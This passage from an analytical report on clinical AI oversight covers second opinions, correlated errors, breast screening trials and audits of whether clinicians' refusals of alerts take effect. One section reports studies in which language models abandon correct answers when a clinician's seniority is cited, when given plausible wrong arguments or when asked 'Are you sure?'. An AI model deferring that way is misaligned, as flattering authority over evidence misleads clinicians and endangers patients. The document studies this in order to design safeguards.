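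The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026 and removes the model card requirements. The office had proposed to "fully remove" them in December 2025, in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the office significantly scaled back its plans in the final version. The changes were mostly to other parts of the proposal, and the office dropped 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), all the source-attribute requirements end on 28 December 2026, together with the duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools.

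The office justified the proposal by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The reasoning in the final rule draws on developers' reports of low engagement among clinical users, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Low engagement is believable, since a doctor making a decision at two in the morning is unlikely to open a settings menu and read a list of 31 items. But the reports come from the companies that bore the cost of the rule, and bedside doctors were never the list's only readers. Whoever decides whether to buy the product has the greatest need to know who was in the training data, and that person may read the list only once.

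Developers may keep supplying the information, and device regulation and anti-discrimination law still apply to some products. Otherwise, a hospital has to ask for the information in its contract. Legal 500 reports warnings from commenters that developers could start charging extra for capabilities the rule no longer requires. The old list is a reasonable first draft of the contract, with two changes. The hospital should require a calibration table and the share of alerts that are true given how common the condition is among its own patients, instead of unspecified "validity". The contract should also name the screen where a doctor will see each known limitation.

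## Checking whether a second opinion is available and independent

A doctor who still doubts an output after reading its sources and warnings needs a second opinion, from a person or another system. Phoning a colleague may not be enough, though nearly every hospital would count it as access to a second opinion. The colleague may be reading the same flawed summary, or may call back after the nurse has given the drug.

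### Who can ask, and how soon an answer comes

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) sorts second opinions by what prompts them. A patient may ask for one because she distrusts a diagnosis, and a physician because he is unsure of his own. Others are automatic, as in German breast screening, where a second expert always checks the first reading. Automatic checks matter a great deal for AI. The night doctor in the invented example had no doubts about the half-page summary, so she would never have asked for a second opinion.

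A hospital can test its own arrangements with four questions.

| Question | What to record | A clear failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may ask? | Whether nurses, junior doctors and patients can ask | Only the person who made the decision can ask for a check on it |
| How quickly does an answer come? | Minutes from request to answer, by hour of the day | The answer comes after the decision had to be made |
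| Does the second reader see the first answer? | Everything the reader sees or hears before committing | "The computer says sepsis. Do you agree?" |
| Can the answer change the decision? | What staff did after the second reader disagreed | The order has already gone through |

Answering the second question requires a trial run. Suppose the invented hospital makes 20 requests over a month, ten by day and ten at night. The typical wait is 12 minutes by day and 95 minutes at night. The sepsis banner calls for antibiotics within the hour, so even if the hospital's policy provides for a second opinion, on most nights it won't come in time for the patients who need it fastest.

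To answer the fourth question, the hospital needs cases in which the first answer is wrong. It can take old cases whose outcome is known, attach a wrong first answer, and count how often the second reader objects and how often the plan then changes. Ordinary agreement rates can't answer the question, because 98% agreement could mean that the first readers are excellent or that the second readers aren't checking.

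In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study about detecting melanoma, some very experienced clinicians said they turned to AI for a second opinion only when they were still unsure after using their own judgement. One GP called it "swarm intelligence", while others thought its opinion carried less authority. Its average accuracy wouldn't settle how much authority it deserves, because these clinicians consult it on the hardest cases, where it may be less accurate.

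### What independence is worth

Suppose two readers each miss 10% of cases of a disease. If they miss cases independently, they will both miss only 1%. Real readers tend to stumble over the same cases, and the benefit of the second one then shrinks quickly. If *p* is the share that each reader misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are independent, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases), then

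P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.10 and ρ at 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

If a first reader misses 100 of 1,000 patients with a disease, an independent second reader who misses 10% of cases would find 90 of those 100. A second reader with the same miss rate, but whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first reader's, would find only 45. A buyer can't distinguish these two second readers by comparing their published accuracy, because both miss 10% of cases when tested alone.

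A hospital can estimate ρ from old cases that both readers judge separately. Suppose each reader misses 20 of 200 cases, and eight of the missed cases are the same. The shared miss rate is 4%, so ρ = (0.04 − 0.01) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.33. This estimate is rough because it relies on only eight shared misses, but it is much better than assuming zero.

Some of the correlation comes from the cases themselves, since a very faint shadow is hard for everybody. The hospital can do little about that, but it can do more about shared information. If the night doctor had rung the pharmacist, the pharmacist would have read the same half page, so his opinion would not have been an independent check for the missing urine culture. A second AI system from a different vendor may be no more independent if both developers trained on the same images, or if both products take their input from the same summary.

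The other avoidable cause is letting the second reader see the first answer. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post on their paper, Kempt and Nagel (2021) describe the reverse problem, in which a physician might look at the machine's second opinion first and work backwards to a diagnosis of her own that fits. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that responds only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis. The software seems more likely to work. The skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, also support having the physician answer first, because physicians who saw written explanations relied on the system more when its answer came before theirs.

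If either reader's flag counts, adding a second reader increases false alarms, even when the two are independent. If each wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, together they wrongly flag 19%. Somebody has to decide which of those flags to act on.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for deciding when to involve a second physician. The physician makes a diagnosis first, and an AI system then makes its own from the same evidence. The physician must get a second opinion from another physician only if the AI contradicts her.

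Kempt and Nagel base their argument on what two doctors do when they disagree. Each can give reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. They think a physician can't have this exchange with a diagnostic system. Tools that show which features mattered most don't fix this, in their view, because the physician reads her own assumptions into the result. She can't argue with the system's answer, but she can't ignore it either, since its purpose is to check hers.

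A clinical AI system has been compared to a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with your diagnosis and then dies before you can discuss it. The argument is that you wouldn't be entitled simply to adopt his view, because he can no longer answer for it, as another living physician could.

In his Oxford thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that doctors can responsibly rely on a model without an explanation of its output. If he is right, a well-tested system's disagreement has some value even when nobody can explain it. The rule still holds up fairly well, because it treats the disagreement as a reason to look again.

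A hospital that adopted the rule would have to decide how large a difference counts. Kempt and Nagel write in their introduction of answers that "deviate too far", but the rule itself requires a contradiction. The hospital would also have to limit the rule to suitable products. Kempt and Nagel intend it for systems that reach a complete diagnosis, which excludes the invented sepsis alert. That alert was false 980 times out of 1,150. If the rule covered it and doctors correctly dismissed 900 of the false alerts, getting a ten-minute opinion from a colleague on each dismissal would take 150 hours.

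#### When both are wrong

Under the rule, an error shared by the physician and the AI goes undetected. How often this happens depends on how strongly their errors are correlated, as the earlier example shows.

| Correlation between misses | Cases both miss | Cases sent to another physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |

The figures are percentages of patients who have the disease, and they assume that the physician and the AI each miss 10% of these patients. A pair whose errors are correlated sends half as many cases for another opinion as a pair whose errors are independent, and has more than five times as many shared misses. A manager who saw referrals fall from 18% to 9% might mistake this for a sign that the system was settling in well.

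In *Agree to disagree*, a reply to Kempt and Nagel, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A physician and a system can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and the physician can't tell which has happened if the system is opaque. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) add that a shared mistake can do harm of its own. They borrow the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke and colleagues for cases where a mistaken AI makes a clinician more certain of a wrong conclusion.

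Jongsma and Sand conclude that consistency would require another physician in cases of agreement too, which would cancel the time AI was supposed to save. They offer this as a possible reason to reject the rule. The first half of their argument is convincing, but the conclusion is too demanding. When readers make fairly independent errors, their agreement is evidence that they are right, and a hospital can check how strong that evidence is without re-reading every case. It could send one in 20 agreed cases, chosen at random, to a physician who sees neither answer. These checks would also reveal a rise in shared errors after a software update, which the rule alone would not.

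#### When the disagreement isn't about the diagnosis

Pozzi and colleagues object instead that the rule treats all disagreements alike. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, agrees that the clot is there but would rather give no blood thinners and watch the patient closely.

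The system and Dr Parker may disagree because they have different evidence. The system has the scan and perhaps the record, while Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard how much he fears another bleed. Or they may have the same evidence and weigh it differently, since guidelines don't settle whether such a small clot needs treatment in somebody likely to bleed. The disagreement also involves values. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious, one about the clot and the other about bleeding.

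A second physician may not help much here, because she could suggest a third treatment and the wait could harm the patient. Dr Parker might do better to take the system's output as a reason to reconsider and settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither Parker nor the system had proposed. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol suits every disagreement.

They are persuasive about treatment, though Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis, where there is more often one right answer. A tired junior doctor who disagrees with a machine at night also needs a more definite default than "it depends on the context". A hospital could keep the rule as a fallback and have the doctor first ask what information each side has that the other lacks. If the system wasn't given the old urine culture, the doctor can discount its advice on antibiotics without waking a colleague.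 If the disagreement is about which risk is worse, the patient is usually the person to ask.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening offers the best evidence on what people do with a case that only the AI has flagged. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further discussion decides whom to recall for tests. The ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm added AI as a third independent reader for about 55,000 women, and any one of the three readers could send a case to discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) tracks what happened to cases according to which readers flagged them.

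| Flagged only by | Cases discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Discussions per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 99 |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 206 |

Radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by a colleague as one flagged only by the AI. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag.

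The recall figures fit two explanations. The discussions may have worked well, discarding about 1,800 false alarms and keeping the real cancers, or radiologists may have dismissed the AI too readily and would have found more cancers by recalling more of these women. Only later follow-up of the women who were not recalled can show which is right, by revealing how many developed a cancer in the place the AI had marked. Any hospital that uses people to arbitrate should plan this follow-up from the start, because otherwise its records will contain the outcomes of the flags that staff accepted and very little about the ones they rejected.

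The trial also complicates the case for the rule of disagreement. It found 19 extra cancers by using AI in addition to two human readings, whereas Kempt and Nagel would let the AI's agreement replace the second human.

A larger Swedish trial, MASAI, came closer to replacing one of the two radiologists. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which the AI's risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read the images. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. In the final results, published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so their readings were not independent of it, yet the arrangement did at least as well as two people. Independence makes a second opinion more valuable, but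 other things also affect how well a whole programme performs. Mammograms are also an unusually simple case because they involve one question, standard images and a result that biopsies and time eventually reveal.

### When the second reader is an AI

When Kempt and Nagel wrote, the problem with diagnostic systems was that nobody could argue with them, whereas language models can be persuaded too easily. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 exam-style clinical questions, each with five possible answers. They told the models that a clinician had chosen a particular answer, and varied only the clinician's job title.

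The table shows how often each model adopted the clinician's answer when that answer was wrong.

| Stated title | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical student | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Resident | 6.9% | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Attending physician | 9.1% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Domain specialist | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |

These figures need a baseline because a model sometimes picks the same wrong answer on its own. GPT-4o got 28.6% of the questions wrong unaided, or about 7% for each of the four wrong options if the errors are spread evenly, so the medical student's mistakes had no visible effect. The specialist's mistakes added nearly ten percentage points. The same calculation gives an increase of about ten points for Claude Sonnet 5 and under four for Qwen3.7-plus, which deferred slightly more to attending physicians than to specialists.

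Deference also distorted how the models responded to good advice. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 10.1 points when the specialist gave the right answers but fell by 3.2 points when a medical student gave the same answers. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy fell by 4.2 points when the student was right. So a junior doctor who has correctly spotted a problem may get less support from the software than a consultant who is mistaken.

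Arguments changed the models' answers far more than titles did. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a plausible argument for each wrong answer, then showed these arguments to the same model after it had answered correctly. It switched to the wrong answer 31.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the challenge came with neither an argument nor a title. When given sound arguments, it corrected 93.5% of its initial errors. A model that accepts bad arguments this often is a poor check on a confident doctor who makes one.

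The number of physicians who disagreed had a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned a correct answer in 2.8% of cases when told that one physician disagreed, and in 39.8% when told that three physicians unanimously disagreed without naming an alternative. Adding a sentence that claimed current guidelines supported the original answer reduced the 39.8% to zero, although the model couldn't check the claim. Seniority didn't always make a challenge more effective. When the researchers repeated the same challenge to GPT-4o for ten turns, a plain "I disagree" changed more answers than a challenge from a senior physician (22.7% against 8.3%).

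Exam questions have one correct answer and no missing information, so rates on real wards may be quite different. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 showed nearly the same pull towards specialists, which suggests that the problem doesn't disappear just because models improve.

An AI second reader should receive the case without the first answer, the reasons for it or the name and rank of the person who gave it, and the software should store the AI's answer before revealing any of these. This is difficult because the chart contains the first doctor's note, which usually includes her diagnosis. Someone has to remove the diagnosis or give the model only the raw results. A hospital can check whether seeing the first diagnosis affects its own product by running 100 old cases twice, with and without that diagnosis, and counting the answers that change.

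Asking the same model again doesn't count as a second opinion. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a test in which ten language models were asked "Are you sure?" without being given new information. Accuracy was lower after the question, with more answers changing from right to wrong than the reverse.

### What patients and staff ask for

Even if AI is a poor check on a confident doctor, people might still want a person to check the AI. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked a panel at Geneva University Hospitals what transparency they would require. The panel included doctors and other health staff, software developers, patients, relatives and medical students. In six one-hour workshops, each attended by 20 to 29 panel members, they discussed AI, sorted possible safeguards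 by importance, rated them for five uses and voted on concrete proposals.

In the sorting exercise, 84% of participants rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential, and nobody called it an accessory. The next three safeguards, including a statement of the model's confidence, were each rated essential by 68%. These ratings are evidence of what participants wanted more than a guide to policy, because the organisers had told them to ignore feasibility, under the rule that "the impossible does not exist". When the group voted on actual proposals, those for human review did well, but support for a right to reach a human contact weakened in the highest-stakes uses, where participants doubted that a hospital could provide it.

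The panel also rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need before accepting each use. The average rating across 18 safeguards rose from 6.54 for a public chatbot that gives information to 7.71 for a system that recommends treatment. The order is plausible, but the rise is small compared with the spread of individual answers, which typically varied by two to four points. The average for diagnosis (7.68) was almost the same as for treatment.

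The ratings for human review alone followed a different pattern. They were highest for triage, where software decides who is seen first, at 9.0, and lower for treatment, at 8.2. In the invented hospital, the ward list is a form of triage, and staff noticed only 15% of the changes the software made to it. Hardly anyone there would therefore think to request human review of the kind of decision for which this panel most wanted it.

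Bjelogrlic and colleagues treat their figures with caution because the participants were volunteers from one hospital, and nobody has compared the participants' stated preferences with their behaviour. The researchers present the workshop method as their contribution and use the figures to show that it produces something a hospital can use.

### A right to a second opinion, and its cost

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), Ploug and Holm argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion if AI was involved in their diagnosis or treatment plan. They prefer rights that belong to each patient over regulation that grades products by risk. This view has some merit, because a product that is low-risk on average can still be badly wrong about a patient who is unlike the people in its training data, which gives that patient a reason to ask for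 a second opinion.

They also don't think the second opinion has to come from a doctor; another independent AI system could provide it. That would make the right much cheaper to honour, but the value of the second opinion depends on whether the two systems make different errors. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the second system will catch fewer than half of the first system's misses, and their agreement will reassure the patient more than it should. Kempt and Nagel would allow an AI to confirm a physician's diagnosis for a doubtful patient, but would bring in another physician if the AI disagreed. For a patient who doubts the AI itself, a physician who hasn't seen its answer seems the better first choice, at least until somebody has measured how often the two systems fail together.

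Jongsma and Sand's worry about lost time applies here too. Kempt and Nagel concede that keeping physicians involved gives up some of AI's speed. They also accept that their rule makes no sense where there are no doctors, and that an imperfect diagnosis there may be better than none.

The amount of physician time needed to provide a right to a second opinion depends on how many patients use it. Suppose the invented hospital has 40 patients a day whose care involves AI, and one in 20 asks for a half-hour review by a physician. Those reviews would take one hour a day, compared with 20 hours if all 40 patients had one. Ploug and Holm expect that few patients will ever contest a diagnosis. If so, the right is practical, at least in a hospital with enough doctors to do the reviews.

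The saving comes from the people who don't ask, but they aren't a random sample. The 71-year-old woman arrived confused in the middle of the night and didn't know that software had summarised her notes, so a right to request a second opinion would not have helped her. Patients like her need a check that happens without a request, such as a pharmacist looking up past cultures in the full record whenever a doctor prescribes a first antibiotic for suspected sepsis. This takes two minutes a patient, so the hospital could probably do it for everyone who needs it.

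## Testing whether a refusal changes what happens

Suppose the pharmacist in the invented hospital finds the old urine culture, and the night doctor decides against the usual antibiotic. The patient benefits only if she then receives a different drug. The order screen may reselect the usual one when the doctor reopens it, or the nurse may already have started the drip. A button for dismissing an output is therefore weak evidence that a refusal changes what happens. A refusal is effective when the patient's care follows the professional's decision soon enough to make a difference.

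### Four things a professional can refuse

Rejecting a piece of advice takes less power than removing the software from a ward, and the same person seldom holds both powers.

| What staff refuse | Invented example | Who usually holds the power | How the refusal can fall short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One output | Rejecting the advice to give antibiotics | The professional treating the patient | A protocol applies anyway |
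| The system's use for one patient | Turning off the sepsis alert for a dying man who wants comfort care only | A senior doctor, if the software allows it | The alert comes back when he changes wards |
| Its use in their own work | Reading the notes instead of the summary | Each professional on paper, the employer in practice | Colleagues still act on the summary |
| Its use in the department | Taking the scores off the ward list | Managers, sometimes after bargaining with staff | Nobody has time to rank patients by hand |

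Refusing to use a system in one's own work is often harder than it looks. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), an article in the magazine of the nurses' union National Nurses United, describes a hospital in Lansing, Michigan, that replaced spoken handovers between nurses with computer-generated reports. Jeff Breslin, a nurse there, found that one report had left out a medicine, and he avoided a possibly harmful dose by searching the notes. He could distrust the report, but he couldn't have a spoken handover unless the nurse from the previous shift took part.

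Staff usually get a say over a whole department by bargaining. At Keck Medicine of USC, a California hospital, nurses objected to Clairvia, software that scores how much nursing each patient needs. They were preparing a picket when management issued a memo saying that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. The memo lets nurses override individual scores, but the software stays in use. Allysha Shin, one of the nurses, told Hwang that it was now up to them to enforce the memo. The test of the memo is whether a second nurse arrives when a nurse says a patient needs one.

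Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital group, has taken different positions with different unions. Its mental health therapists in Southern California have a contract that limits AI to paperwork and other background tasks, according to their union in KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*. Therapists in Northern California struck for a day in March 2026, partly to get the same terms. Kaiser replied that AI does not make care decisions and that an agreement should leave room for technology that supports clinicians. It has also agreed with another group of unions to include workers' input in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, which is useful but does not give workers the power to refuse.

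### Following a refusal to the patient

To test refusals, an auditor records what the professional wanted, what the patient received, and the time of each. The hospital has to set the deadline for each kind of refusal beforehand, such as the moment the needle goes in for a blood test or the first dose for an antibiotic. There are five common ways to fail this test.

| After the refusal | Invented example | Where it shows |
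| --- | --- | --- |
| An order still fires | The doctor dismisses the banner, but the blood test has its own trigger | Order log |
| A protocol still applies | A nurse gives fluids because the ward's sepsis protocol says so | Drug and fluid chart |
| A manager must approve | The request for a different antibiotic waits until eight in the morning | Times of request and approval |
| The alert returns | The next hourly score brings the banner back, with the advice ticked | Alert log |
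| The decision comes too late | The nurse drew the blood ten minutes earlier | Times of sample and refusal |

In all five cases the alert software may record "dismissed by doctor", so its own log can't serve as the evidence.

That log also misses refusals made outside the software. A nurse who thinks an alert is wrong may phone the doctor or wait, and if the screen has no way to refuse, those are her only choices. So the auditor has to ask staff at the end of a shift what they tried to stop. Testing each kind of refusal on a made-up patient in the training copy of the software is quicker and endangers nobody, but training copies often lack the connections to the laboratory and the pharmacy, where many of these failures happen.

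### The effective refusal rate

The results fit in one figure:

effective refusal rate = refusals after which care followed the decision in time ÷ all attempted refusals

Suppose the invented hospital follows 200 refusals. Of these, 150 took effect, a default or protocol undid 30, and 20 came too late. So 75% of refusals took effect, with a 95% interval from about 69% to 80%. The auditor should leave out any case where the doctor changed her mind after a new result, since nothing overruled her.

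The average hides where the trouble is.

| What staff refused | Refusals | Took effect | Undone | Too late | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice in the banner | 120 | 114 | 2 | 4 | 95% |
| The automatic blood test | 50 | 12 | 24 | 14 | 24% |
| A statement in the summary | 30 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 80% |

Doctors can easily reject advice because nothing happens until they act. But the blood test happens unless somebody stops it, and a cancelled order comes back with the next hourly score. The summariser undid four corrections to summaries when it wrote a new half page from the same notes the next morning and repeated the mistake.

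The rate doesn't show whether the refusals were wise, which needs a separate measurement. It can also rise for a bad reason. If doctors learn that cancelling the blood test is useless and stop trying, those 50 refusals drop out of the count and the rate becomes 138 out of 150, or 92%. The hospital should therefore always report the number of refusals next to the rate.

### What a low number of overrides can mean

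Suppose the hospital's systems make 1,000 recommendations in a month and doctors override 20 of them. The doctors may agree with the other 980, but they may also be too tired of alerts to read them or have decided that objecting is futile, so a manager who assumes agreement may be wrong.

The hospital already has a rough check for the sepsis alert. Only about one alert in seven is correct, so doctors who examine these patients should often decide against antibiotics. If they followed the advice 98% of the time, they would treat many people who do not have sepsis.

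A better check is to look for disagreement that nobody recorded. The hospital gives other doctors 100 cases in which the first doctor accepted the recommendation, without showing them the system's answer. Suppose they would have done something else in 18 of them. Some of that difference is normal, because doctors also differ from each other without the software. If they differ in 10 of 100 similar cases with no recommendation, that leaves 8 of the 18 to explain. The same rate across all 980 accepted recommendations gives about 78 cases, four times the number of recorded overrides. In some of these, the system may have rightly changed the doctor's mind. With 100 cases in each group, the gap could still be chance, so a real study would need several hundred.

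Telling fatigue from futility takes more kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Agreement | Fatigue | Futility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors who have not seen the answer | Mostly decide the same | Often decide differently | Often decide differently |
| Time spent before accepting | Long enough to read | A second or two, less on busy shifts | Varies |
| Errors planted in test cases | Noticed and overridden | Missed | Noticed but left alone |
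| Phone calls, paper lists and other detours | Few | Few | Many |
| Overrides after the hospital makes refusals work | Little change | Little change | Rise |

The test in the last row is the most convincing because the hospital changes one thing and observes the effect. It could stop the cancelled blood test from being reordered automatically on two wards and change nothing on two others. If cancellations rise only on the wards where cancelling now works, doctors had been objecting silently. The right remedy depends on the explanation. Training staff to be more alert doesn't help a nurse who noticed the error but had no way to act on it, while a tired doctor needs fewer alerts more than a better cancel button.

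### Sepsis alerts that nurses thought were wrong

Adam Hart was working in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada, when the computer flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. Scientific American reports that the charge nurse told him to start IV fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, an Associated Press story carried by the Manila Bulletin, reports that the patient got a slow infusion instead only after a nearby physician stepped in.

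The alert may well have been right about sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment the protocol attached to it, so a more accurate alert would not have helped this patient. A hospital can reasonably defend such a protocol, because sepsis kills quickly and a rule prevents arguments from delaying treatment. But the rule had no working exception for a patient it could harm, and the nurse who noticed this lacked the authority to make one. An audit that looked only at the fluid chart would count this as a successful refusal. The audit should also record whose refusal worked, since on another night there may be no physician within earshot.

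Other nurses say they can dismiss alerts, but that doing so takes extra work. E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Hwang that he could spend close to an hour following up false alerts, because he has to call the attending physician and they both have to write a report. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, said that its sepsis alerts often flag the wrong patients and that she has sent people to intensive care when the alert had not gone off. Hwang's article includes no reply from either hospital.

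Both employers had answered similar criticism in KQED's *Nurses Warn Patient Safety at Risk as AI Use Spreads* (2024). Kaiser said that AI does not replace human assessment and that its alert for patients at risk of serious decline, in use at 21 hospitals, saves about 500 lives a year. Ashish Atreja, the chief information officer at UC Davis Health, said that many health systems have safeguards that they may not have shared widely. Kaiser's figure is the company's own, and even if it is right, it measures the benefit across all patients, not whether a nurse at the bedside can refuse the alert.

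### Scores that nurses could not change

National Nurses United surveyed its members from January to March 2024 and received over 2,300 responses. Among nurses whose facilities use scores to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices capture images or sound to assess things such as pain and wounds, 29% said they could not change the software's assessment.

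Each percentage covers only nurses in facilities that use that kind of tool, and the press release does not give their number. Hwang omits this condition and reports that 29% could not override the system when they disagreed. The union also campaigns against how hospitals use AI, though *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that it does not oppose the technology altogether. Nurses with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. The press release includes no reply from employers. In a statement to KQED that April, Kaiser responded to the union's protest in general terms and did not address whether nurses could change scores.

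If a locked score is only advisory, a nurse who disagrees can note her disagreement and call the doctor, but if it sets how many nurses work the next shift, her disagreement has no effect unless somebody changes the number. Half of the respondents said their employer uses software to measure how ill patients are and predict how much nursing they will need, and 69% of that half said the result does not match their own assessment. The survey did not establish whether the software or the respondents were right. A hospital could find out by having a second nurse assess the same patients without seeing either result.

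### A target for staying close to the estimate

An employer can let staff override an algorithm and still discourage them from doing so. The nH Predict algorithm estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. The health news outlet STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%. For a 20-day estimate, 1% is less than five hours. Case managers could still disagree with the estimate in principle, but acting on almost any disagreement big enough to matter would have meant missing the target.

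UnitedHealth replied that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions, which follow Medicare's rules. Patients' families sued. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced doctors' judgement. The case gives auditors a reason to ask for staff performance targets as well as software logs, because such a target would by itself produce a low override count.

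### Kaiser's mental health questionnaire

A professional can refuse an output only if she sees it before it takes effect. In July 2026 the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) complained to California's health plan regulator and the US Department of Labor that Kaiser had removed that chance. Patients in Northern California who think they have anxiety or depression can fill in an online "e-visit" form. The union says software then refers them to a type of care within seconds, with no sign that a licensed clinician has reviewed their answers. Until 2023, therapists made these referrals in phone calls of 10 to 15 minutes.

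The union's evidence includes four completed forms. Their questions come from two standard questionnaires, and the maximum scores on this version are 24 for depression and 21 for anxiety.

| Depression score | Anxiety score | What the screen offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Stress support, self-care apps and classes, or contact with the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with an outside company |
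| 14 | 13 | The same |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with another company, or therapy at Kaiser |

The patient in the last row gave the most severe answer to every question, and the union says the screen did not show how soon the appointment should be. The form uses eight of the nine standard depression questions and omits the one about thoughts of self-harm, although its opening page tells people with such thoughts to call their clinic.

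Kaiser disputes the union's description. In CBS News' *Kaiser mental health workers bring contract fight over AI to San Francisco*, a spokesperson said that therapists and union representatives had given input on the tool and that every screen shows a phone number for a live person. The spokesperson also said the tool does not rely on AI to diagnose, make clinical decisions or judge whether care is medically necessary. Kaiser told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Kaiser faces complaint over automated behavioral health triage system*, that members get non-urgent appointments in six days on average and that it had offered the union a joint committee on AI.

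The regulator was investigating when CalMatters published *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* on 29 July 2026. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, a Chinese-language account of a *Mercury News* story, reports that when the *Mercury News* asked Kaiser about the complaint that autumn, a spokesperson did not address it and said that clinicians make the care decisions. The allegations remain unproven, and the union was in a long contract dispute with Kaiser when it made them.

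Kaiser has not disclosed how the tool works. The four results would fit a simple scoring rule, in which case the tool may not be a clinical AI system in the sense used here, but the same test of refusal applies. The four forms show that a referral can appear immediately, but not whether a clinician reads the answers later. Kaiser wrote in December 2025 that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and replies within four hours. The regulator could settle this by asking when each referral was made, when a clinician first opened the answers, and how many referrals a clinician then changed. One Kaiser therapist, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, told CalMatters that she typically sees patients about two weeks after the system has triaged them. If she is the first clinician to judge how urgent a case is, she can disagree with the triage only after the patient has waited about two weeks.

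### Controls that make refusal work, and what they cost

**A reason field** asks staff why they refused. The answers can reveal a fault, for example if fifty doctors all type "on dialysis". But if only staff who refuse have to give a reason, the form discourages refusal, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues warned. The hospital can instead ask for a reason after every tenth decision, whether the doctor accepted or refused. For 1,000 recommendations a month, at 30 seconds a reason, this takes 50 minutes. The refusal should take effect before anyone types a reason. Keck's older software made better use of reasons than most, because nurses could add them to argue for a higher level of care.

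**A required first judgement** means the doctor records her own view before the software shows its answer. This keeps her view independent and leaves a record of any disagreement, even if she later defers to the software. It can't work fully for an alert, which is meant to bring her to a patient she wasn't thinking about. The alert could still call her to the bedside but withhold its treatment advice until she has entered an assessment. This takes a minute or two in an illness where minutes matter, and busy staff may learn to type "unsure" every time.

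**A delay before automatic action** gives someone time to cancel. In the invented hospital's sample of 1,150 alerts, holding each blood test for 15 minutes would make 170 patients with sepsis wait longer. It could spare up to 980 others the test, but only if a doctor looked at the screen within those 15 minutes. If night doctors usually take 40 minutes to look, the delay harms patients with sepsis without giving doctors a real chance to refuse.

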